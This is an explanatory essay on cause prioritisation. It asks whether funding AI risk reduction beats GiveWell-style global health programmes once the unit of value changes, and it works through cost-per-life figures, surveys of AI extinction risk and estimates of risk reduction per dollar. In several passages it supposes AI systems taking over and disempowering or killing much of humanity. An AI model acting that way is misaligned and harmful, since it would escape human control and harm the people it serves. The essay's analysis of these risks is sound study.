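# Does AI risk still rank above global health when the unit of value changes?

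## What is being compared, and what can a change of unit do to a ranking?

AI risk reduction is spending meant to lower the chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. It includes research on keeping AI systems under human control. Global health means proven programmes for poor countries, such as malaria nets. The usual benchmark is the programmes that GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, funds after estimating how much good each does per dollar.

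Some donors and researchers rank AI risk reduction above global health. Distributing bed nets saves children's lives, while AI work at best somewhat lowers the probability of disaster, so ranking them requires a common unit. Several units are in use, and because they count different things, a ranking that holds in one may fail in another.

### Four units

Saving one *present life* means preventing one premature death among people alive today. A net that keeps a four-year-old from dying of malaria saves one present life, and so does a drug that keeps a seventy-year-old from dying of pneumonia.

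A *remaining life-year* is one further year lived by someone alive today. If the four-year-old lives to 64 and the seventy-year-old lives to 80, the child's survival is worth 60 remaining life-years and the older person's is worth 10.

A *WELLBY*, or wellbeing-year, is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one person for one year. In an example from the Happier Lives Institute's *The WELLBY*, someone who rises from 5 to 6 and stays there for a year gains one WELLBY. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* uses the same definition. Valuing programmes that lengthen lives also requires a *neutral point*, the score at which a further year of life is neither good nor bad for the person. An extra year lived at 5 adds three WELLBYs if the neutral point is 2, but none if it is 5.

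A *share of future value* is an outcome measured as a fraction of all the value the future could hold, including value for people not yet born. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) gives an example. Suppose that removing every threat to humanity's survival this century would make survival 20 percentage points more likely, and that the resulting future would be 10% as good as the best one we could feasibly reach. The gain is 20% of 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse stipulate that extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. They value other futures by comparing them with gambles. A future is worth 0.1 if you would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a 10% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise.

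Funders also combine different outcomes into their own units. GiveWell (2025) sets the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1, and on that scale averting a death is worth 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a forty-year-old. A programme that averts 100 deaths at age one, where the weight is 127, is worth 12,700 units. GiveWell says it is unsatisfied with these weights, which grew out of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* gives a similar set of conversions between lives saved, WELLBYs, years of healthy life and doublings of income. Converting one unit into another therefore depends on someone's judgement about what matters.

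### Expected value and falls in risk

Nobody can identify the people whom work on AI risk has saved, so the comparison uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten people for certain. Not everyone accepts that these are equally good. Rethink Priorities, a research group that launched a fund spanning several causes in 2026, calculates its estimates under eight attitudes to risk, one of which is plain expected value.

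Cost-effectiveness is the expected value that a dollar buys. Donors need to know what the next dollar will buy, which may be less than the average dollar did. GiveWell (2021) illustrates this with a hypothetical bed-net programme. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. A further $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, which is not the actual cost in either group of areas.

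A fall in risk can be measured in percentage points or relative to the starting risk, and the two are easy to confuse. Cutting a 10% risk to 9% is a fall of one *percentage point* and a *relative reduction* of 10%. If the starting risk is 10%, the claim that a programme "reduces AI risk by 1%" could mean a fall to 9% or to 9.9%. With 8.2 billion people at stake, the first would avert 82 million expected deaths and the second 8.2 million. The lower the starting risk, the more the two readings differ. At a 2% risk, they differ by a factor of fifty.

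### Whose benefits count

Choosing a unit of value partly means deciding how to count people who do not exist yet. On the *total view*, adding a good life is worth as much as adding the same amount of wellbeing to existing lives. The textbook chapter *Population Ethics* defines a population's value as the number of people times their average wellbeing, so 100 people at level 10 and 200 people at level 5 make equally good worlds. The *person-affecting view*, in the strict form used here, counts only benefits and harms to people who already exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarised the thought behind it by saying that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

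The person-affecting view and the total view differ on how bad extinction is. On both views it is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but on the total view it is also bad because it prevents every good life that would have followed, and there could be an enormous number of those.

Both views have awkward implications. The total view leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any flourishing population, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. The simplest person-affecting view implies that creating people with wonderful lives is no better than creating the same number with mediocre ones. *Population Ethics* rejects person-affecting views and reports that utilitarians largely agree. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, nonetheless works through the person-affecting case and leaves the impersonal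 one, which includes possible future generations, for later work. That seems reasonable for someone who has not settled the question.

The moral view and the unit are related but separate choices. Present lives and remaining life-years exclude the unborn by definition, while shares of future value include them. WELLBYs can be summed over the people now alive or over everyone who will ever live.

### The comparison as a ratio

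Let aᵢ be the amount of outcome i that a dollar buys through AI work, gᵢ the amount it buys through global health, and uᵢ the weight of that outcome in the chosen unit. The comparison is then

R = (Σ uᵢaᵢ) / (Σ uᵢgᵢ)

If R is 5, a dollar of AI work does five times as much good as a dollar of global health. Rethink Priorities scores a fund with a sum of this kind, multiplying the fund's impact in each of six periods by that period's weight and adding the results. The periods run from the next five years to everything beyond 500 years.

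A new unit can change the ranking only if it changes how much outcomes weigh relative to each other. Multiplying every weight by the same constant multiplies both sums by that constant, so the ranking stays the same. Counting life-years in millions therefore doesn't affect the ranking, and neither would setting a doubling of consumption at 100 and scaling up GiveWell's other weights to match.

There is also a limit to how much that can do. As long as no weight is negative and global health achieves at least a little of every outcome, the same ratio is equal to

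R = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ/gᵢ), where wᵢ = uᵢgᵢ / Σ uⱼgⱼ

Each wᵢ is the share of global health's total value that comes from outcome i. The shares add up to 1, so R is a weighted average of the ratios aᵢ/gᵢ and must lie between the smallest and largest of them.

Some invented figures make this easier to see. Suppose a given sum averts an expected 300 deaths of five-year-olds and 900 deaths of forty-year-olds through AI work, against 100 and 90 through global health. AI work is ahead by 3 to 1 on children and by 10 to 1 on adults. Now apply the weights that GiveWell has used over the years:

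| Weights | Child's death averted | Adult's death averted | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | 48 | 85 | 7.3 |
| After a 2019 survey in Ghana and Kenya | 100 | 100 | 6.3 |
| Current (ages five and forty) | 134 | 86 | 5.6 |

GiveWell went from valuing the adult more to valuing the child more. This is a large change of moral opinion, but R fell by less than a quarter. R stays between 3 and 10 for any non-negative weights.

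R has no upper limit if global health achieves none of an outcome that AI work does achieve. If future generations count as another outcome, and AI work achieves one unit of it and global health none, R under GiveWell's current weights becomes (117,600 + u) / 21,140, where u is the weight on future generations. On the person-affecting view u is zero and R stays at 5.6. With u at one million R is 53, and with u at one billion it is about 47,000. A staff member at Rethink Priorities confirmed to a reader that its model behaves in this way, with any weight meaningfully above zero on the period beyond 500 years giving funds that work on catastrophic risks a very large score. The group reduces the effect by dividing its confidence among 14 worldviews, some of which place no weight on the far future.

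The result therefore depends heavily on whether the zero is right, and often the zero is there only because nobody modelled the effect. If we credit global health with a thousandth of a unit in the invented example, R can never exceed 1,000, whatever the weight on future generations. The economists Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that in some standard population models saving lives today can raise the population permanently, which would make the credit far from negligible.

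A zero on the AI side also matters, because if AI work does nothing for the incomes of poor households and global health does something, a unit with enough weight on income can bring R as close to zero as one likes. Negative weights remove both the upper and lower limits on R. This can happen with WELLBYs, because when the neutral point is above the score that people report, each extra year they live counts as a loss.

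The most disputed number in the whole comparison sits inside aᵢ. Suppose a dollar of AI work lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δp, and the catastrophe would destroy an amount Lᵢ of outcome i. If that is the only way AI work does good, aᵢ is Δp times Lᵢ, and

R = Δp × (Σ uᵢLᵢ) / (Σ uᵢgᵢ)

Δp is *tractability*, or how much a given amount of money or work lowers the risk, and it stands outside the sums. If someone thinks AI work is ten times less effective than its supporters believe, they should divide R by ten in every unit. The choice of unit affects only the fraction. Two people can therefore agree about what matters and still rank the causes differently, so before arguing about population ethics it helps to check whether they disagree about value or about tractability.

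Setting R to 1 and solving for the fall in probability gives the *break-even risk reduction*, the fall at which a sum spent on AI risk does as much good as the same sum spent on global health. This figure is often more useful than R because we can calculate it without knowing how much risk a dollar removes, and then ask whether the sum could plausibly reduce the risk by that much.

### The running example

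Suppose a donor has $1 billion, the amount Coefficient Giving committed in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Assume averting a death through global health costs $5,000, which is within the $3,500 to $5,500 range that GiveWell reports for its top charities. If that price holds for the whole sum, the money averts 200,000 deaths. If each child saved lives another 60 years, that is 12 million life-years.

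The other side of the comparison is the 8.2 billion people now alive, who have an average of 40 years left. Bostrom gets the 40 by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73 and rounding. A catastrophe that killed everyone would take 8.2 billion present lives and 328 billion remaining life-years. One that disempowered humanity could destroy most of the value of the future without taking any present lives.

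All of these are round numbers, and small differences between the causes mean little. GiveWell calls its own cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough", and it has trials and mortality data to work from, which estimates of AI risk mostly lack. The labels for the result are correspondingly wide:

| R, AI risk reduction relative to global health | Label |
|---|---|
| 100 or more | AI risk dominates |
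| From 10 up to 100 | AI risk leads |
| Between one tenth and 10 | The causes are competitive |
| Below one tenth | The ranking is reversed |

In the invented example, the causes remain competitive under all three sets of GiveWell weights. With a weight of one million on future generations, AI risk leads, and with a weight of one billion it dominates, unless global health also gets some credit for future generations.

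## What does a dollar buy in each cause before any unit is applied?

In the running example, $1 billion spent on global health averts 200,000 deaths. For AI risk, the matching quantity is how many percentage points $1 billion would cut from the probability of catastrophe. Several published estimates imply figures that differ by a factor of several thousand.

### Deaths averted through global health

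GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, puts the average cost per life saved on grants from 2022 to 2024 at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives that bring Nigerian babies to vaccination clinics, and $5,500 for bed nets. In 2026 GiveWell made its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, the grant should prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100.

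GiveWell gets these figures by multiplying a chain of estimates. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* sets out the chain for nets in Nigeria, starting from a notional $1 million:

1. Reaching one child under five costs $20.20, so the money reaches about 49,500 children.
2. About 22% of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves 38,500.
3. The nets protect each child for 1.2 years.
4. Malaria would otherwise kill 0.68% of these children a year.
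5. Nets prevent 55% of those deaths.

The product is about 170 deaths averted, at roughly $5,875 each. GiveWell then adjusts for benefits and drawbacks not included in this calculation, for the charity's performance, and for the chance that GiveWell's grant displaces other funders' money. These adjustments lower the cost to about $4,300 per life saved.

Displacement, where other funders respond to a donation by moving some of their own money elsewhere, can considerably reduce what the donation achieves. In a worked example for malaria medicine, GiveWell (2024) estimated that $3,000 averts 1.3 deaths before adjusting for displacement and 1.0 after. Most estimates for AI work leave out this adjustment.

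The death rate is the most uncertain step in the Nigerian estimate. GiveWell's 25th and 75th percentiles for it are 0.34% and 1.02%, and varying the death rate alone across that range moves the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness from 7 to 22 times that of handing out cash. For a similar net campaign in Uganda, GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* gives a best guess of 18 times cash and a range from 7 to 27.

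Because of the optimizer's curse, anyone who picks the best-looking programmes from noisy estimates will also tend to pick ones whose impact is overestimated. GiveWell responds by marking down inputs it finds implausible. For instance, it cuts by 87% one trial's estimate of how much deworming children raises their adult income, though it concedes that it usually cannot check whether such adjustments bring it closer to the truth. Programmes may also save the same high-risk children year after year while the models count a new child each time. GiveWell's *Are our top charities saving the same lives each year* estimates that this overstates the impact by about 10%, with a worst case of 80%.

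Still, GiveWell can test parts of its model. Before the Congo grant, it compared nearby households across province borders where only one side had recently received nets. It found that net campaigns reduced malaria infections and child deaths. An error of two or three times in the cost per death averted seems quite possible, but one of a hundred times doesn't.

The next billion dollars may also buy less than the last. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* puts the year's funding at $427 million and the expected number of lives saved at about 86,000, or just under $5,000 each, although some of the money went to programmes with other aims. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered grants that were at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, while the average across all its grants was about 16 times. A grant that only just qualifies therefore does about half as much good per dollar as the average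 one. If a Nigerian grant at 15 times the benchmark saves a life for $4,300, a similar grant at 8 times would save one for about $8,000, and $1 billion at that price would save about 125,000 lives. The running example's figure of 200,000 is therefore a little high for global health if the whole $1 billion is added to what GiveWell already funds.

### What the aid cuts did to the price

The US aid cuts of 2025 could have left excellent programmes without money, making it cheaper for private donors to avert a death. That April, GiveWell reported forecasts that US global health aid would fall by about half in the 2026 fiscal year.

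US aid cuts left smaller funding gaps than many donors feared. Teryn Maddox, who directs research at GiveWell, explained in a GiveWell podcast (2025) that by December the US government had restored most of the money for life-saving programmes, and Congress had appropriated the same total for 2026. It was less clear how much of it the government would spend, and Maddox expected between 50% and 100% of past levels. On Maddox's rough estimate, only 5% to 10% of even a perfectly allocated US aid budget would be above GiveWell's bar, and much of that part survived the cuts. Maddox therefore doubted that hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of new opportunities would appear above the bar. Of the $418 million that GiveWell approved in 2025, about $53 million was for needs that the cuts had directly created.

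HIV is the main exception. GiveWell could not establish how far the cuts had reduced HIV services, or for whom. A GiveWell podcast episode with the Clinton Health Access Initiative described significant drops in HIV testing and worse effects to come. Cheap opportunities may still open up there, but for now there is no good reason to move the estimated cost per death averted far from $5,000.

### The probability of an AI catastrophe

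In the most quoted survey, from 2023, AI researchers estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version. The table also includes a forecasting tournament from 2022 and a poll of people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting world events.

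| Respondents | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 89 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 80 experts in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment, no date | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment, no date | median 10% |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | median 25%, mean 34% |
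| Harvard audience before the event | AI causes extinction or disempowerment | median about 50% |

Much of the spread comes from who answered. People who already worry about AI are more likely to attend a talk about it or make a career of it, which raises the figures in the bottom two rows. The superforecasters have the best claim to skill at prediction, but they answered before most of the recent progress in AI. The language models' answers add very little because, as Kauk points out, they probably reflect published polls and other human writing.

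Disagreement within groups is just as wide. The middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from well-known people, including Yann LeCun (below 0.01%), Yoshua Bengio (20%) and Roman Yampolskiy (99.9%).

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the researchers' survey frames its question. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, agrees in its *FAQ* that seemingly unimportant framing choices can affect answers, so it asks the question in several ways.

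The calculations below use a starting risk of 10%, which is a reasonable round number, though someone who trusts the superforecasters would use a far lower one. The choice matters less than the attention it gets would suggest, because it affects only estimates of relative reductions. For those, starting at 1% instead of 10% makes the fall in percentage points ten times smaller. An estimate already in percentage points doesn't depend on the starting risk, except that the reduction can't be larger than that risk.

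### Extinction and disempowerment

Four of the six rows in the table combine extinction with disempowerment, an outcome that could leave everyone alive. One summit attendee put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future could still have value.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to estimate deaths and extinction separately from the risk of AI takeover. If AI takes over, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, on average across the possible outcomes, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. For someone who believes the risk of takeover is 10%, these estimates imply an expected loss of 5% of present lives and a 2.5% chance of extinction. Two people who quote "10%" and "2.5%" may therefore hold the same belief, with one giving the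 risk of takeover and the other the risk of extinction.

In the ratio R, the share of people a takeover would kill affects the size of the loss, Lᵢ, not tractability. If half of humanity would die, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point averts 41 million expected deaths, compared with 82 million if everyone would die. That factor of two is small beside the other uncertainties here. The difference could be much larger for someone who expects AI systems to keep nearly everyone alive. If only 5% of people would die, the figure drops to about 4 million. There is very little evidence about what share would die, because it depends on the goals of AI systems that don't yet exist and on how violent a takeover would be.

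### Estimates of how much risk money removes

The oldest figure still in circulation comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which estimated that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. Later users of the estimate could not tell whether this meant one percentage point or a relative reduction, or how many years the spending had to last. If it had to last 30 years, the total would be $3 billion. Each $1 billion would then reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point if the 1% is absolute, or by about 0.03 percentage points if it is relative and the starting risk is 10%.

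Another figure comes from the target for a proposed fund, which would have looked for projects that cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for between $100 million and $1 billion. At those prices, $1 billion buys a reduction of between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points. The proposal covered all existential risks, and its pricing was based partly on measures such as refuges, which have little to do with AI. It also described what a good project should achieve, which is weaker than evidence that such projects exist.

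A third approach starts from people instead of dollars. A *microdoom* is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so 10,000 microdooms make one percentage point. The estimate that introduced the term used three models of a field of about 350 people:

- In the first, a workforce of ideal size would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, with each further person adding less than the one before. One additional career averts 49 microdooms.
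- In the second, growth from 350 to 10,000 people cuts the risk by 10 points in a straight line, and one additional career averts about 10.
- In the third, the existing 350 people already cut the risk by 10 points between them. That is an average of 286 microdooms each, but because a tenth of them do 90% of the good, someone in the middle averts only 31.

The 20 and the 10 are assumptions, and everything else is calculated from them. If a year of one researcher's work costs $250,000 with overheads and a career lasts 20 years, $1 billion pays for 200 careers, and the first two models give between 0.2 and 1 percentage point.

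*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a low case and a median case. In the low case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of reducing extinction risk by 1%. In the median case, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of reducing it by 5%. The post multiplies these reductions by all the years of life at stake without first multiplying by the probability of extinction, which effectively treats them as percentage points. The expected reductions are 0.01 points for 200,000 years of work and 2.5 points for 12,500 years of work. At $250,000 a year per researcher, $1 billion buys 0.0002 points in the low case and 0.8 in the median case. If the reductions were meant to be relative, a starting risk of 10% would make both figures one-tenth as large.

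Two estimates give the cost of a one-in-a-million reduction in risk. A 2026 estimate is $1.2 million. Earlier papers that compared AI safety with preparing food supplies for disasters had a median estimate of $2.5 million, based on the last dollar of the first $3 billion spent.

| Estimate | Fall in risk per $1 billion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, read as percentage points | 0.3 |
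| 80,000 Hours, read as a relative reduction | 0.03 |
| Proposed fund | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Microdooms, one additional career | 0.2 to 1 |
| LessWrong, low case | 0.0002 |
| LessWrong, median case | 0.8 |
| $1.2 million per one-in-a-million reduction | 0.08 |
| $2.5 million per one-in-a-million reduction | 0.04 |

The two rows at 0.8 or above depend on the assumption that a small field has large effects. The LessWrong figures are also averages over everyone's work, so they are weak evidence of what the next donation would add.

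### Why later money may achieve less

If a field's most valuable projects come first, dividing its total effect by its headcount overstates what one more person adds. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, a 2022 calculation, argued that the chance of 500 researchers averting a disaster is probably much more than half the chance of 1,000 doing so, which means the second 500 add less than the first.

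Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, guesses that the first $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk is very cost-effective, but expects the world to spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades. A donation now adds to that larger total, and Todd thinks it achieves 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion. Todd therefore doubts that someone who cares only about people alive today should prefer funding existential risk reduction to funding GiveWell's charities.

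A simple model gives about the same discount. Suppose that every doubling of total spending cuts the risk by 5% in relative terms, which is half a percentage point from a starting risk of 10%. The amount that one more billion buys then depends on how much the world has already spent:

| Already spent | What another $1 billion buys |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.5 points |
| $10 billion | 0.07 points |
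| $100 billion | 0.007 points |

The 5% is a guess, taken from the default setting of a career calculator that a student posted online in April 2026. The student has admitted crediting a team of forecasters with a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe when their estimate was 25%, and with a timeline forecast they never made, and says other numbers are probably wrong too. This section uses the calculator's idea of a fixed effect per doubling but none of its results.

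The AI safety field has grown a lot since the older estimates were made. The microdooms models used a field of 350 people. A count in September 2025 found about 1,100, and *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts the number at around 2,000. These counts probably define the field differently, but in the first microdooms model the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the size of the field, so growth from 350 to 2,000 cuts that value from 49 microdooms to about 9. The food-supply papers assumed that the world would spend only $3 billion on AI safety, which now looks far too low, especially if one includes what AI companies pay their own safety staff. Attendees of the 2026 summit broadly agreed that the field lacks talented people more than money. If so, a sudden extra billion dollars would be hard to spend well.

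Todd's discount is uncertain. One reply was that AI safety is such a young field that there may have been no easy wins for the first billion dollars to fund. Much early spending went into recruiting and training people, which could make later money more productive. Researchers can also now run experiments on highly capable systems that did not exist when the field had 350 members. Returns seem more likely than not to have fallen, but a hundredfold fall is a pessimistic estimate.

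### Safety work that does harm

Nearly all these estimates assume that safety work can only lower the risk. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes how such work could raise the risk instead. Research that gets AI systems to do what people want also makes them more useful, so companies are more likely to deploy them. If making AI safe is very hard, developers will release some systems that they wrongly judge safe enough. The danger is smaller if failures come gradually, because developers then have a chance to notice and correct them.

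Some critics inside the field think past safety research has already sped up AI development by making the technology easier to sell. Others worry about work that merely reassures people. According to the LessWrong estimates, some researchers' work is probably net negative, but people disagree about whose.

If help and harm would be equally large, a probability q of doing harm multiplies the expected benefit by 1 − 2q. The expected benefit falls by a fifth at q = 10%, by three fifths at 30%, and to zero at 50%. By default, Rethink Priorities assumes that a small AI safety project has a 3.6% chance of having any effect, and that any effect has a 30% chance of being bad. Global health programmes can have unwanted effects too, but a donor who buys nets has trial evidence that they prevent deaths, while a donor to AI safety has to argue that the effect would be good as well as how large it would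 be.

### What $1 billion might buy

A working estimate is that $1 billion reduces AI risk by 0.001 to 0.1 percentage points, with 0.01 as the middle figure. The top of the range matches the proposed fund's most optimistic price and is close to the 2026 estimate of $1.2 million per one-in-a-million reduction. The bottom is based on ten times the fund's least optimistic price, to allow for diminishing returns and for work that backfires. The optimistic microdooms and LessWrong figures are above this range because they are based on large effects and, in most cases, a much smaller field than today's. The LessWrong low case is below it. A particular grant could also have no effect or increase the risk.

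The evidence behind this range is very weak, and it is not a confidence interval. A survey can show that GiveWell is wrong about how many children sleep under nets, but nobody can observe the probability of an AI catastrophe before or after a grant, and no trial has measured how much any programme changes it. Each of the AI figures above starts from someone's guess about what a whole field might achieve, and several of the people guessing work in that field or want others to join it. Many of the estimates fall between 0.01 and 1, but this agreement means little because their authors come from a small community and read one another's work. Estimates of 0.0001 points or a whole point per $1 billion are outside the working range, but no existing data would disprove them.

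## Does AI risk lead when the unit is the life of someone alive today?

When the unit is the present life, every death averted has the same weight, whatever the person's age. To match the 200,000 deaths that $1 billion averts through global health in the running example, AI work must avert an expected 200,000 deaths among the 8.2 billion people now alive. The break-even risk reduction is therefore

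200,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000024, or 0.0024 percentage points.

If the risk starts at 10%, that means it falls to 9.9976%. AI work breaks even when lowering the risk by one in a million costs $41 million.

The middle estimate is that $1 billion reduces the risk by 0.01 percentage points, about four times the break-even. The table shows the results if the true figure is ten or a hundred times smaller or larger.

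| Fall in risk per $1 billion, in percentage points | Expected deaths averted | Cost per death averted | R | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 8,200 | $122,000 | 0.04 | The ranking is reversed |
| 0.001 | 82,000 | $12,200 | 0.4 | Competitive |
| 0.01 | 820,000 | $1,220 | 4 | Competitive |
| 0.1 | 8.2 million | $122 | 41 | AI risk leads |
| 1 | 82 million | $12 | 410 | AI risk dominates |

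The working range covers the three middle rows. AI risk is ahead at the middle of that range and behind at the bottom. It leads only if $1 billion buys at least 0.024 points, and it dominates only if $1 billion buys at least 0.24 points, which is more than twice the top of the range.

These figures assume that the catastrophe kills everyone and comes soon. If an AI takeover killed half of humanity, as Ryan Greenblatt expects on average, R at the middle figure would fall from 4 to 2. If it killed 5%, R would be 0.2. Timing matters because AI work can't save people who have already died of something else. The median person alive today is a little over 30, so roughly half of today's population would have died before a catastrophe 50 years from now. R could also be higher, because an extra billion dollars for global health might avert only 125,000 deaths, which would raise R to between 6 and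 7. None of these changes alone takes the middle estimate out of the competitive band.

### Published costs per life

In August 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated what it costs to save one present life, or the equivalent, through several kinds of work:

| Work | Cost per present life |
|---|---|
| Reducing existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| Reducing AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare, converted into human lives | $450 |
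| Reducing existential risk from pandemics | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

The top row is only the proposed fund's target price, converted into lives. Lifland arrived at the $375 for AI as follows:

1. Lifland started from the 80,000 Hours estimate and assumed 30 years of spending, so that $3 billion reduces AI risk by 1%.
2. Lifland read the 1% as a relative reduction and took a starting risk of 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord. The risk then falls by 0.1 percentage points.
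3. With 8 billion people alive, that averts 8 million expected deaths.
4. $3 billion divided by 8 million is $375.

AI work costs one-twelfth as much as global health per present-day life saved. The 1% in the older estimate is ambiguous, and if Lifland had read it as a percentage point, the cost would have been $37.50 per life and AI's lead 120 to 1.

Because the estimates are so fragile, Lifland counted causes as roughly equal if they were within a factor of ten or a hundred of each other, and so did not take the twelvefold difference to show that AI risk leads. Lifland also suspected that 80,000 Hours had been too optimistic about tractability. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at a large foundation, thought AI risk was substantially less tractable than 80,000 Hours had estimated, given the projects donors could fund.

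Benjamin Todd's discount for later money has a larger effect. It divides what a dollar achieves by 10 to 100, which raises AI work's cost per life from $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500. Lifland's figure for global health is $4,500, so AI work is slightly cheaper at the low end of that range and about eight times more expensive at the high end. The two causes are competitive throughout. The discount may be too large here, because Todd measured it from the first billion dollars, while the $375 is already an average over $3 billion.

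Other estimates have been similar. An older model of AI safety work put the cost at between $16 and $12,000 per life in the present generation. In an online discussion, one participant considered spending $500 million, then enough to double what the foundation Open Philanthropy had put into AI safety. Another participant replied by multiplying four guesses: an 80% chance of human-level AI in our lifetimes, a 5% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe, a 10% chance that such a catastrophe means extinction, and a 1% share of the problem solved by the money. The result is 0.004 percentage points, about three times the break-even for that sum. The first participant thought the 5% and the 10% were too low. Dividing any one of the guesses by four could reverse the result.

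### Is the threat to people now alive reason enough?

Lifland was answering several writers who wanted to argue for work on existential risk without asking anyone to care about the distant future. In the best-known version, *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued that advanced AI, if it arrives within a few decades, could kill "you and everyone you know". Alexander thought this would interest people more than starting with the moral value of descendants in the year 30,000.

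Part of Alexander's argument is about persuasion, and that part is hard to disagree with, since people don't need a theory of population ethics to want to stay alive. But Alexander also claimed that people who care about the long term and thoughtful people who care about the short term would rarely choose different projects. Whether that claim about priorities holds depends on cost.

Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million to save through global health charities. He doubted that the two groups would disagree in practice, because $30 million spent on existential risk could probably achieve much more than a one-in-a-million reduction. Lifland replied that this was far from obvious. A rate of $30 million per one-in-a-million reduction equals $3 billion per 0.01 percentage points. That is only three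 times the most that the proposed fund meant to pay, and a factor of three is well within the error of such estimates.

On the working range, a one-in-a-million reduction costs between $1 million and $100 million, so Alexander's $30 million falls inside it. A donor who cares only about present lives could reasonably choose either AI work or nets. Lifland concluded that a *strong* priority for existential risk probably requires future people to count. Todd agreed, and the conclusion seems right. In a later exchange with Lifland, Alexander said that extinction would be extra bad even compared with many billions of deaths, which means valuing more than present lives.

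This unit also excludes the loss of future generations, which many people think sets extinction apart from other catastrophes. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. If only people alive today count, the second war is about 1% worse. The guide ranks AI risk first, but only after counting future generations.

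In the comments on Alexander's post, William MacAskill worried that people who learn about AI risk purely as a threat to themselves may end up wanting AI developed faster. They may also learn how much they could gain from advanced AI, including much longer lives, and think the danger is small by comparison. So people who care only about those alive today may not support all safety work, especially work that would delay AI.

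### What a government would pay

Economists have asked the related question of how much a country should spend to protect its own citizens from AI. US agencies generally value a *statistical life* at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of average US income.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, built a model around this value. A typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of several years. Spending more means consuming less now in exchange for a better chance of living through the years that follow. Future generations have no weight. At the best level of spending, the share of income spent, s, satisfies

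s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, and η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. Since $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, V is 180. With a risk of 1% and a deliberately low η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the person should spend a little under 2% of income.

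In the full model, Jones assumed a 1% risk over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations to allow for uncertainty. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The effectiveness of spending and the length of the period varied too. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65.1% of the runs it was at least 1% of GDP, which for the US is more than $310 billion a year. In 33.1% it was zero, because the risk was too small or money did too little to reduce it. When the risk ranged from 0% to 10% instead, the average rose to 20.7%. For an article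 by Dave Gilson (2026), Jones described the right amount as "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

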